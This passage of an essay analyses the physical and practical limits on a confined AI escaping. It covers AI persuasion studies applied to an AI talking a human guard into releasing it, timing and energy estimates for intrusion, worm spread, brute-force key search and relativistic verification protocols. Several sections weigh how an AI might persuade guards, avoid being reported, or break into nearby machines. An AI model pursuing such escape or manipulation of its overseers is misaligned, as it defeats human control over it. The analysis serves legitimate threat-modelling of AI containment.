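A system with no useful network connection may still be able to talk to people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. Participants were randomly assigned a human or an AI and weren't told which. Half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes, and a typical one had six exchanges. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

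The human persuaders had financial incentives to try hard, and three of the four groups were skilled or experienced. Members of the public earned an hourly wage, with a £10 bonus for the best. A second group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

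| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points out of 100 | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are shifts relative to the control group. The AI's effect was about 13 points, which doesn't mean that 13 per cent of people changed sides. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, even the largest was four points below the AI average.

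The debaters' coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and started almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups and versions they tested, the number of these claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Supplying information was the most effective strategy in Hackenburg's earlier large study of political persuasion, published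 in *Science* in 2025, and the researchers instructed the AI to use it in the new experiments.

These results weaken the argument that persuading someone requires a lot of computation to simulate their mind. The AI did better than experts by giving strangers a lot of information quickly. The claims didn't have to be true, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. A cap on speed and length would take away the AI's advantage over skilled people, but the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

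In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Half of these conversations lasted at least 10 minutes. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

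The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about the policy proposals, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading is somewhat reassuring if an AI needs lasting support, but it is less relevant to an escape, which might require only one bad decision by a guard.

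### The energy and time of a conversation

An AI that writes six replies of 294 words each produces about 1,800 words, or 2,400 tokens. An allowance of 10,000 tokens also lets it read the other person's messages and plan its answers. Under the same assumptions as before, the conversation takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and has a thermodynamic floor of 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ joules. One kilowatt supplied for a day would power 1.5 trillion such conversations at the floor, around 180 for every person alive. If the AI used a thousand times as many tokens, the floor would still be under a tenth of a joule.

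Real chips would use 200 joules for the conversation at peak efficiency and 2,000 at a tenth of peak. At the 4 joules per token estimated from rental prices, it would take 40,000 joules, or 0.011 kilowatt-hours. A human persuader's brain uses about 17,000 joules in 14 minutes, which is within the range of these estimates. Even on the highest estimate, the rack could run 2,000 conversations at once.

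A confined AI would struggle to find 2,000 people to talk to, because its operators may let it talk to only one engineer. That engineer also limits how fast a conversation can go. An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs seven and a half minutes to read 1,800 words, about half the typical conversation, however quickly the AI writes them. If the engineer reads messages only twice a day, six exchanges take three days.

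### A participant and a guard

The engineer's resistance is much harder to estimate than the energy. Participants in the experiments had signed up for paid conversations and faced no penalty for changing their minds. They could donate at most £1, from a bonus they had just received. A guard has a rule to follow, a job to lose and usually a colleague to ask. Guards also know they are talking to an AI that may be trying to get something from them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but those studies did not test people who were guarding something.

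Some differences from the experiments favour the confined system. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers with 14 minutes, while a model that has helped an engineer with work for months may have earned some trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective, but they don't know whether repeated conversations would add to the effect. Role-plays that Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002 came closer to the guard's situation. He played a confined AI by text and, by his account, persuaded some volunteers to release it, but he kept the conversations private.

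None of this gives a success rate for persuading a guard, but an example shows which constraints would matter. Suppose each conversation has a 1 per cent chance of success, so the system needs 100 conversations on average. The thermodynamic minimum for all 100 is less than 0.006 joules, and real chips would use about 1.1 kilowatt-hours on the highest estimate. If the guard agrees to one conversation a day, they take more than three months. If the guard also reports one refused request in twenty, the system has about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before the first report. Requiring a second guard to agree, as RAND proposes, would reduce that chance further and add almost nothing to the energy used.

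## Whether the speed of light slows an attacker more than a defender

When a guard reads messages only twice a day, waiting for the guard slows a conversation far more than the time signals take to travel. A break-in that involves only machines has no such wait, so light delay could matter more there. It can slow both the system's round trips to a distant computer and the signals between the chips the system runs on.

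### Exchanges across the Atlantic

Suppose the rack is in London and the system is trying to break into a computer in New York, about 5,570 kilometres away. A signal in fibre takes about 28 milliseconds to get there, and the reply takes another 28. If the system has to make 10,000 exchanges and must receive each reply before sending the next message, the signals spend just over nine minutes travelling. Real cables don't follow the shortest route, so the actual time would be somewhat longer.

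The system would spend longer writing messages than waiting for them to cross the Atlantic and back. A model that needs 10 milliseconds per token takes a second to write a 100-token message, about 18 times as long as the round trip. Writing 10,000 such messages takes nearly three hours. In AISI's test on the Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Adding 10,000 transatlantic round trips would have made it about 1 per cent longer.

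Many tasks also don't need so many exchanges in sequence. If the system can work on 100 lines in parallel, with 100 exchanges in each, the travel time drops to under six seconds. The first machines a confined system would need to get past are also often much closer than New York. If one is 100 metres away in the same hall, a signal takes half a microsecond each way, so all 10,000 exchanges add 10 milliseconds of travel time.

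An attacker would finish nine minutes sooner with instantaneous cables, so light delay does bind in the narrow case where the attacker wants to finish as early as possible. It doesn't bind if the attacker only has to finish before someone notices and intervenes.

### How fast intruders and defenders move

A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, which is enough time for a signal to cross the Atlantic and return three times. Responding to a break-in takes much longer, because someone has to see the alert, work out what has happened and decide which machines to disconnect. ReliaQuest, a security company, reports that containing an intrusion takes an average of 16 hours without automation and four minutes with AI tools like those it sells.

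Security companies also measure *breakout time*, which is how long intruders take to move from the first machine they enter to others. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025 and a fastest case of 27 seconds. It calls this a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of four minutes among ReliaQuest's customers. A later CrowdStrike report, from August (2026), describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

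*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Criminal groups often specialise, with one group breaking in and handing its access to another. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The groups became over a thousand times faster by preparing the hand-off in advance, while signals between their computers travelled no faster.

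The table converts these times into successive round trips between London and New York, at 56 milliseconds each.

| Interval | Time | Round trips that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Median hand-off between criminal groups (Kutscher) | 22 seconds | 390 |
| Fastest breakout (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds | 480 |
| Average containment with automation (ReliaQuest) | 4 minutes | 4,300 |
| Average breakout (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes | 31,000 |
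| Average containment by hand (ReliaQuest) | 16 hours | 1 million |
| Median time before detection (Kutscher) | 14 days | 22 million |

These companies sell protection against intruders, so they have a reason to make intruders look fast. Each also sees only its own customers and cases. The two average breakout times are close, but the fastest cases differ by a factor of nine. If the companies do exaggerate, real intruders take longer and light delay accounts for an even smaller share of their time. ReliaQuest's four-minute containment figure needs more caution because the company is advertising its own product.

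CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest credit AI with much of the increase in speed. But Kutscher does not think AI directly caused the breaches of 2025, and attributes the vast majority to ordinary failures by people and organisations.

### Two worms and a simulation

Network delay has slowed some real attacks. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, spent most of its time waiting for replies and took 37 minutes to double in number. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compares it with Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003 and did not have to wait for replies, but was limited by the capacity of network connections. Slammer reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer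 Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its initial doubling time as 8.5 seconds, about 1/260 of Code Red's.

Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing airlines to cancel flights and cash machines to fail. Administrators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites had begun blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had long since infected almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues conclude that people cannot respond to such a worm in time, so defences must be automatic.

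People had time to protect their machines before the Slammer worm spread. A researcher found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Anyone who installed the patch was protected from Slammer, however fast it spread.

*The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated how quickly a worm could spread among about a million vulnerable computers if its author prepared it for maximum speed. The fastest version reached 95 per cent of them in 510 milliseconds. Another version, which had to wait for a reply from each computer, took 1.3 seconds, and delay was probably its main limit. Nobody had reported such a worm outside a simulation.

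The simulation used delays measured across the internet in February 2004, which averaged 103 milliseconds one way. The speed of light accounts for only part of this delay. In 103 milliseconds, a signal in straight fibre would travel 20,600 kilometres, more than halfway round the Earth. Two random points on the globe are on average 10,000 kilometres apart, or 50 milliseconds in fibre. If the measured computers were no farther apart on average, at least half of the delay came from detours, equipment and slow local connections.

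A worm could take even less than half a second. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, found that a more efficient worm could spread to a million computers nearly twice as fast under the same assumptions. A worldwide attack that starts in one place still can't finish in less than the 100 milliseconds a signal in fibre needs to reach the far side of the Earth, but a person needs about twice that long just to react to a light. An attack limited by light delay is therefore far too fast for people to stop while it is under way.

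An escaping language model would not spread like the simulated outbreak unless it had a suitable worm ready and a million computers shared the same flaw. If it had to generate text for each computer separately, a single 100-token message would take about as long as the whole outbreak.

### Warnings and local defences

Automatic defences can react in milliseconds, but their warnings travel no faster than the attack. Suppose a computer in London attacks computers in New York and Paris at the same moment. The attack reaches Paris, about 340 kilometres away, after 2 milliseconds and New York after 28. Equipment in Paris takes 10 milliseconds to recognise the attack, and a warning takes about 29 more to reach New York. The warning therefore arrives 41 milliseconds after the launch, about 13 milliseconds later than the attack.

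Staniford and colleagues also point out that one site may not have enough evidence to recognise an attack. Defences therefore have to compare evidence from several sites, and a very fast worm could finish before they do. Since distance alone doesn't give defenders enough time, the network would have to hold back some suspicious traffic, they conclude, until the defences had checked whether it was dangerous.

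A defence that sits beside the computer it protects is much better placed, because it doesn't have to warn anyone first. A computer in New York that answers a message from London waits at least 56 milliseconds for a follow-up that depends on the answer. In that time, a 5-gigahertz processor beside it completes 280 million clock cycles, which it can use to examine the last message. Here light delay slows the attacker more than the defender, and some protocols that rely on timing deliberately use this delay.

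The defender's advantage depends on the attacker being far away. If the rack is in the same hall as its target, the gap between messages shrinks from 56 milliseconds to one microsecond, or 5,000 clock cycles. The attacker's thinking time may still give the defence a second or so, but no law of physics guarantees that delay. If the defence has to ask a person before it blocks anything, signal travel time hardly matters at either distance.

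### Size against speed in a large mind

Light delay inside a system limits how large and how fast it can be at the same time. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this with a ratio he calls S:

S = length / (signal speed × time for one step).

A high S means many steps pass while a signal crosses the system. The human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and a neuron takes about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. For a language model spread across a 100-metre hall, with 10 milliseconds per token and signals in fibre, S is only 0.00005. If each token requires 200 successive crossings of the hall, they add 100 microseconds, or 1 per cent of the time per token.

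The delay is long when measured in clock cycles rather than tokens, because a 5-gigahertz chip goes through 2,500 cycles while a signal crosses the same hall. Someone reading the model's output would never notice this delay, but engineers have to plan around it, as they do for signal delays inside a single chip.

Sandberg assumes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so a mind running at human speed could be that wide before signal delays slowed it. In a mind that runs 10,000 times faster, a signal has 10 microseconds to cross, so the maximum width drops to 3 kilometres. The table extends this to the higher speeds that Yudkowsky and Soares think physics may permit, and shows how long two ordinary waits would seem to such a mind.

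| Speed relative to a human | Largest size before delay slows it | London–New York round trip would seem to last | A one-minute wait for a human would seem to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 kilometres | 0.056 seconds | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | 3 kilometres | 9 minutes | 7 days |
| 1 million | 30 metres | 16 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 billion | 3 centimetres | 1.8 years | 1,900 years |

A mind 10,000 times faster than a human would fit easily in a data centre. At a million times human speed, light delay would start to affect its design, and it would have to be smaller than the data centre's hall.

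These sizes apply only if the whole mind has to act in sync. According to Sandberg, the brain copes with its own delays by having quick, low-level parts handle most perception and movement, while slower, high-level parts step in when needed. He conjectures that a mind with more such levels could be much larger and still work as a single mind, with its highest levels running slowly.

His imaginary designs, which nobody knows how to build, show that speed matters as much as size. "Zeus" is a diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius whose parts switch a trillion times a second, giving it an S of about 4 × 10¹⁰. "Chronos", a ball of matter denser than an atomic nucleus, has a radius of only about 100 kilometres, but it works at the speed of nuclear reactions, so its S is 3 × 10²⁰, billions of times higher.

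An escaped system might face a more practical version of the problem if it had to run on machines far apart. If half of a model ran in London and half in New York, with one round trip per token, each token would take 66 milliseconds instead of 10. That is still about 11 words per second, faster than most people read. If all 200 crossings spanned the Atlantic, one token would take 5.6 seconds. A system with enough hardware could avoid these delays by running a complete copy in each city.

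### Delay in training

Training is a series of steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters starting from the result of the last. If a run has a million steps and signals cross a 100-metre hall 400 times in each step, they spend a total of 200 seconds travelling. Even if network equipment made every crossing take 100 times as long, the total would be under six hours.

If two data centres, in London and New York, train one model together and exchange results once per step, the round trips add less than 16 hours to a 100-day run. The run would need about 154 million successive steps for the delay alone to take 100 days.

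The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. If the centres exchange one 2-byte number for each of 10¹¹ parameters, they send 200 gigabytes per step. At 100 gigabits per second, this takes 16 seconds, or 185 days over the whole run. Cannell's estimate that scattered data centres might train 10 to 100 times less efficiently is therefore plausible for slower connections, but light delay would not be the main cause. Sandberg quotes an old saying among network engineers that money can cure bandwidth problems, while delay is harder to reduce because the speed of light is fixed. The problem in this example is bandwidth, so someone who can buy better connections could solve it.

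### Processes that run in real time

Sandberg deliberately leaves out limits on how a mind interacts with the physical world, which could slow a fast system much more than light delay does. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, and a parcel flown from New York to London spends around seven hours in the air. A guard who wants to sleep on a decision will take until the next day to answer, even if the question comes from a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person.

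Suppose a project takes a human team 100 days, 60 of them spent thinking and 40 waiting for experiments. A system that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes the thinking in under nine minutes but still waits 40 days for the experiments, so the project goes only 2.5 times faster. Further increases in thinking speed would save only minutes. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer design which says that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

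These waits are set by processes in the world, not by how fast signals travel. Even if every cable carried messages instantly, the concrete would take just as long to set and the guard would sleep just as long. The waits are therefore not evidence that the speed of light holds an AI back, but they are good evidence that a system which thinks 10,000 times faster cannot do everything 10,000 times faster.

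A capable system can reduce the waiting without speeding up any single process. If the 40 days consist of 20 two-day experiments in a row, better planning might reduce them to five experiments and ten days. The system might also run several experiments at once, or replace some with sufficiently accurate calculations. A confined system has fewer of these options, but it can also choose a plan that needs no experiments, deliveries or human decisions, possibly by breaking into one machine from another.

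Human slowness then becomes a problem for the defenders. If the engineer who reads messages twice a day checks the security logs only that often, an intrusion can go unnoticed for up to twelve hours, long enough for about 770,000 successive exchanges with New York.

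## Where a defence does force an attacker up against a physical bound

Intrusion and persuasion usually take little computation because the attacker can look for an easy way in. A defender who closes the easy ways can set a task so large, or a deadline so short, that physical bounds start to matter. For example, if an intruder had to guess a random 128-bit key and tested a different key in each of 770,000 exchanges with a computer in New York over twelve hours, the chance of finding the right one would be about 2 in 10³³.

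### Trying every key

A *symmetric cipher* uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The most widely used is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. An attacker who has a scrambled message and some idea of its contents can try one key after another until the result makes sense. There are 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

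Assume that a conventional computer erases only one bit for each key it tries. This is very generous, because it leaves almost no energy for the test itself. At Landauer's limit and 300 kelvin, trying every 128-bit key releases

3.4 × 10³⁸ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10¹⁸ joules,

which is 31 gigawatts for a year. The 100-kilowatt rack would take about 310,000 years to draw that much. Trying every 256-bit key releases 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, nearly 3 × 10²² years of the sun's output. On average the attacker finds the key halfway through, which only halves these figures.

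The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the best-known version of this argument in a 1996 textbook and reprinted it in *The Doghouse* (Schneier, 2009). He used kT per bit instead of kT ln 2, and a temperature of 3.2 kelvin, roughly that of empty space. On those assumptions, a year of the sun's output could run a 187-bit counter through all its values, leaving no energy to do anything useful with it. A typical supernova could do the same for a 219-bit counter. Schneier took this as a strong sign that no computer made of matter will ever search all 256-bit keys.

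For 128-bit keys, thermodynamics alone is less reassuring. The 31 gigawatts are under 1 per cent of the world's power production, so a large country could supply them. Existing chips would need far more power. *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms* (Perlner and Liu, 2017) estimates that testing one key takes roughly 3 million logic gates. At 10⁻¹⁶ joules per gate, the whole search takes 10²⁹ joules, or 650 million years of the world's power production. The gate count comes from a quantum circuit, and an ordinary chip would need fewer gates, but even a thousandth of that energy would take the world 650,000 years to produce.

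The energy use of real chips therefore protects a 128-bit key today. Landauer's limit adds a guarantee about future chips, which is very strong for 256-bit keys because no improvement in conventional chips could make the search feasible.

Bremermann's bound doesn't rule out a brute-force search for a 256-bit key. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at that bound, would process 8 × 10⁷⁴ bits per second. If each bit counted as one key, it would try all 2²⁵⁶ keys in about two minutes. At Landauer's limit, the same search would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of almost two billion suns. These results are consistent because Bremermann's bound limits speed, while Landauer's sets the minimum heat released. Landauer's limit and the state of engineering therefore protect a 256-bit key.

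### Reversible computers and quantum search

In the mailing-list message *septillion operations per second* (2001), the cryptographer Ian Goldberg wrote that Schneier's argument is incorrect because reversible computing can use less energy than the argument assumes.

Perlner and Liu, then at NIST, the American standards institute, calculated how much less. In the model they use, random heat pushes a reversible computation both forwards and backwards, and a small amount of energy per gate makes forward steps slightly more likely. The less energy the computation uses, the more slowly it moves forward, so a patient attacker can use much less than kT per gate.

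For a key search, the machine can do without this push entirely. A computation of ℓ steps that moves at random needs about ℓ² moves to reach the end, which is hopeless for a long calculation. But a search can visit the keys in any order. Wandering among them at random takes longer than going through them systematically, but only by a factor that grows with the length of the key in bits. The machine then uses energy mainly to set up its memory. Leaving out constant factors, the minimum energy for searching N keys in time t is

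E ≈ ħ × g × m × d × N / t,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The other letters describe the circuit that tests one key: g is its number of gates, m its memory in bits and d the number of steps it takes in sequence. Perlner and Liu estimate these at 3 million, 1,000 and 100,000.

With these values, searching all 128-bit keys in one year needs only 3 × 10¹¹ joules, an average of 11 kilowatts, which the rack's power supply could easily provide. But the machine would also need about 8 × 10³¹ bits of memory, roughly the capacity of 300 quadrillion 30-terabyte drives. Ideal reversible computing would therefore remove the energy obstacle for 128-bit keys but not the hardware obstacle, and it would not bring 256-bit keys within reach.

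| Assumption | All 128-bit keys | All 256-bit keys |
|---|---|---|
| One erasure per key at 300 kelvin | 10¹⁸ joules | 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules |
| One bit change per key at 3.2 kelvin (Schneier) | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ joules | 5 × 10⁵⁴ joules |
| Ideal reversible search lasting a year (from Perlner and Liu) | 3 × 10¹¹ joules | 10⁵⁰ joules |
| Earth-mass computer at Bremermann's bound | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ seconds | About 2 minutes |

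For comparison, the sun gives off 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year.

Quantum computers reduce the work differently, by needing fewer tests. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds one right answer among N possibilities in about 0.79 × √N tests. For a 128-bit key, that is roughly 2⁶⁴ tests instead of 2¹²⁸. Schneier's *Quantum Computing and Cryptography* describes this as effectively halving the key length, so a 256-bit key would be as strong against a quantum computer as a 128-bit key is against an ordinary one.

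In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda calls this threat a common misconception, because the tests in Grover's algorithm have to run one after another. He assumes that a gate takes one microsecond and that each test needs 232 gates in sequence, so a single machine would need more than 100 million years to find a 128-bit key.

Adding more quantum computers speeds up the search much less than adding ordinary ones would. Splitting the keys among 65,536 ordinary computers cuts each machine's work by a factor of 65,536, but splitting them among as many quantum computers cuts it only by the square root of that, 256, so the total work rises 256 times. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that there is no better way to divide the job. By Valsorda's figures, finishing in ten years would take 140 trillion quantum circuits running without interruption. For a 256-bit key,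 the same calculation gives about 5 × 10⁵² circuits, several hundred times the number of atoms in the Earth.

Perlner and Liu also find that Grover's algorithm and their wandering classical search both need energy proportional to N/t. In the scenario most favourable to quantum computers, Grover's algorithm lets an attacker search 2⁴⁶ times as many keys as a conventional approach, a gain of 46 bits of key length. With their estimates for near-future hardware, the gain is about 4 bits. Schneier's rule therefore overstates the quantum threat to symmetric keys, but anyone who follows it and uses 256 bits is safe whether or not the rule is right.

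### The one-time pad

Even an exhaustive search that used no energy would fail against the one-time pad, the last resort in RAND's example. Suppose an operator encrypts the order REFUSE by shifting each letter by its own secret, random number of places through the alphabet. There are 26⁶ possible keys, about 309 million, and at one erasure per key an attacker could try them all using about 10⁻¹² joules. One key gives REFUSE, another gives LOOSEN, and the rest give every other string of six letters. The attacker learns only the order's length, which was already visible in the ciphertext.

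AES differs from a one-time pad because its key is usually much shorter than the message. If someone encrypts a thousand letters of English with a 128-bit key, almost every wrong key produces gibberish, so an attacker who could search all the keys would recognise the right one. A one-time pad's ciphertext doesn't contain enough information to identify the message, so its protection comes from information theory.

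The pad hides a message but doesn't stop anyone from altering it. An attacker who correctly guesses that the order is REFUSE can shift the encrypted letters so that they decrypt to LOOSEN, without learning the key. The rack would need a separate way to check that an order is genuine.

### Deadlines that light cannot meet

A defender can use light delay by setting a deadline for replies. In *distance-bounding*, a verifier sends a randomly chosen bit and times the reply, which depends on that bit. If the responder is 60 metres away, the bit takes 200 nanoseconds to arrive and the reply takes another 200 to return, so the reply can't arrive in under 400 nanoseconds unless the responder guesses. A guess at a one-bit reply is right half the time, but 64 guesses in a row are all right only about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts.

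Slow equipment weakens the test because each nanosecond the verifier allows for processing lets the responder be 15 centimetres farther away. Fibre causes a similar problem because signals travel faster through air (*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons*, 2025). An honest device at the end of 60 metres of fibre replies after 600 nanoseconds, but an impostor using radio could reply in the same time from 90 metres away.

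Deadlines can also stop people from changing their answers. In *bit commitment*, Alice fixes a choice that Bob can't see until she reveals it. In the relativistic version, Alice and Bob each have one agent at each of two distant sites. Alice's agents agree in advance on the choice y and a secret random number b. At the first site, Bob's agent sends a random number x, and Alice's agent replies with a = xy − b. At the second site, Alice's other agent reveals y and b, and Bob's agents later check that xy = a + b.

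With y = 1, b = 3 and x = 5, the reply is a = 2. To pretend that y was 2, the agent at the second site would have to announce b = 8, which requires knowing x. Light hasn't had time to bring x from the first site, so the agent can only guess. (Real protocols use a finite set of numbers, which keeps the choice hidden from Bob.)

The protection lasts only as long as light takes to travel between the sites, unless the agents renew it with further exchanges. *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment* proposed an early theoretical scheme that needed communication capacity that grew exponentially with time. *Practical relativistic bit commitment* (2014) reports a commitment that lasted 2 milliseconds between sites 131 kilometres apart. *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment* (2016) extended this to a day with sites only 7 kilometres apart. Light crosses that distance in 23 microseconds, so the agents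 had to complete billions of exchanges on time.

### Proving who you are without revealing a secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues used light's travel time to make such a proof secure without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard. They compare the method to police questioning two suspects in separate rooms.

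The statement in their experiment was that the points of a network with 588 points and 1,097 links can be coloured using three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Such a colouring can be very hard to find but is easy to check. A customer could publish the network, keep the colouring secret, and prove their identity by showing that they know it.

Two provers agree in advance on a disguised version of the colouring, which gives each point two numbers that reveal its colour only when combined. In each round, each of two verifiers asks their own prover about one link, requesting either the first or the second number at each end. If the verifiers ask about the same link and request different numbers, they can combine the answers to check that the two ends have different colours. If they request the same number for a shared point, they can check that the provers' answers match.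 The provers use a fresh disguise in every round, so the verifiers never learn the full colouring.

Cheating provers would need to coordinate their answers, and the deadline prevents this. The two pairs stood 60 metres apart, and every round finished within 192 nanoseconds. The deadline is 200 nanoseconds, the time light takes to cover that distance, because news of the other prover's question has to travel only one way. About half a million rounds took one second, and provers who did not know the colouring had at most an e⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

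This guarantee covers only provers without quantum equipment. *Entangled* particles can give matching results at a distance without carrying a message, and Alikhani and colleagues did not know whether provers could use this to cheat. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, consider the original protocol vulnerable to such cheating. They replaced it with a protocol based on bit commitment and proved that provers who share entangled particles can't cheat in the new one. With the pairs 300 metres apart, their version ran in 0.22 seconds, whereas an earlier protocol with the same protection would have taken about 10,000 years.

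Proving one's location is harder. Suppose two verifiers send questions that should meet at a device between them. Two impostors, one near each verifier, can copy the questions, exchange them and both answer on time, though neither is where the device should be. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, countered this attack with entangled particles, whose states nobody can copy. With verifiers 195 metres apart, they confined the device to a stretch about two and a half times shorter than the best non-quantum method could achieve. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026) reports another experiment, with a range of 74 metres.

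No such scheme can be secure against attackers with unlimited entanglement. Kavuri and colleagues assume that their attackers have very little entanglement before each trial, and say that longer questions would protect against attackers with more. The scheme's security therefore depends on how much entanglement the attackers have as well as on the speed of light.

### Three conditions for a bound to bind

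Ciphers and deadlines force an attacker up against a physical bound only under three conditions:

- no shortcut avoids the expensive work;
- no other route leads to what the attacker wants;
- the defender can raise the attacker's cost at will, without paying much more.

Defenders can usually make an attack harder. Using a 256-bit AES key instead of a 128-bit one makes encryption about 40 per cent slower, according to Schneier, and multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by 3.4 × 10³⁸. Similarly, doubling the number of rounds in a timing protocol doubles the running time but squares the already tiny chance that cheating succeeds.

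An attacker may still have a shortcut. Before encrypting data, most internet connections use *public-key* methods, which let strangers agree on a key. Shor's algorithm, another quantum method, attacks the mathematics behind these methods instead of trying keys. Valsorda cites an estimate of 70 million gates for breaking a common 256-bit public key, which would take about 12 minutes at 10 microseconds per gate. No quantum computer can do this yet, but he thinks the threat makes replacing these methods urgent.

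AI systems have also begun to find shortcuts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Human experts had examined HAWK for more than two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The model took about 60 hours and used $100,000 worth of computing. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the attack cut the work of breaking a small test version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which a 96-core server completes in under four hours.

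Breaking the strongest version of HAWK remains far out of reach, but a better idea reduced Anthropic's estimate of the work from 2²⁸⁸ gates to 2¹⁸². At one erasure per gate, and with the same physical limit on the energy of each erasure, the minimum energy falls from 10³² years of the sun's output to about a year and a half.

AES has held up much better. The same model sped up an attack on a weakened version, with seven of the ten rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack is still impractical. That is good evidence that AES is secure, though it doesn't prove that no shortcut exists.

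The requirement that the attacker has no other route fails most often. Before it found the flaw in HAWK, Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in several major encryption libraries, which Anthropic attributes to errors in implementing sound algorithms. Between 2006 and 2008, a mistaken change to encryption software in Debian, a version of Linux, left only about 32,768 possible keys of each type and length. If testing each key erases one bit, trying them all takes at least about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, compared with 10¹⁸ joules for searching all 128-bit keys.

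An attacker who steals a key doesn't have to search for it. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. The mathematics of the signatures was sound, but it gave no protection once the intruders had the key. The National Security Agency has likewise succeeded without breaking the hardest ciphers.

People also choose weak keys. A key derived from a password of eight random lower-case letters has only 2 × 10¹¹ possible values. At 5 nanoseconds per guess, one processor can try them all in 17 minutes.

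Defences based on physics have the same weakness. Kavuri and colleagues cite successful attacks on *quantum key distribution*, which uses quantum mechanics to reveal eavesdroppers. The attackers exploited flaws in the devices without breaking any physical law.

These cases, like the famous breaches of air gaps, can't show how often defences fail, but they suggest that a capable attacker will look for the key or a programming error long before considering an exhaustive search.

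### What a confined system gains and loses

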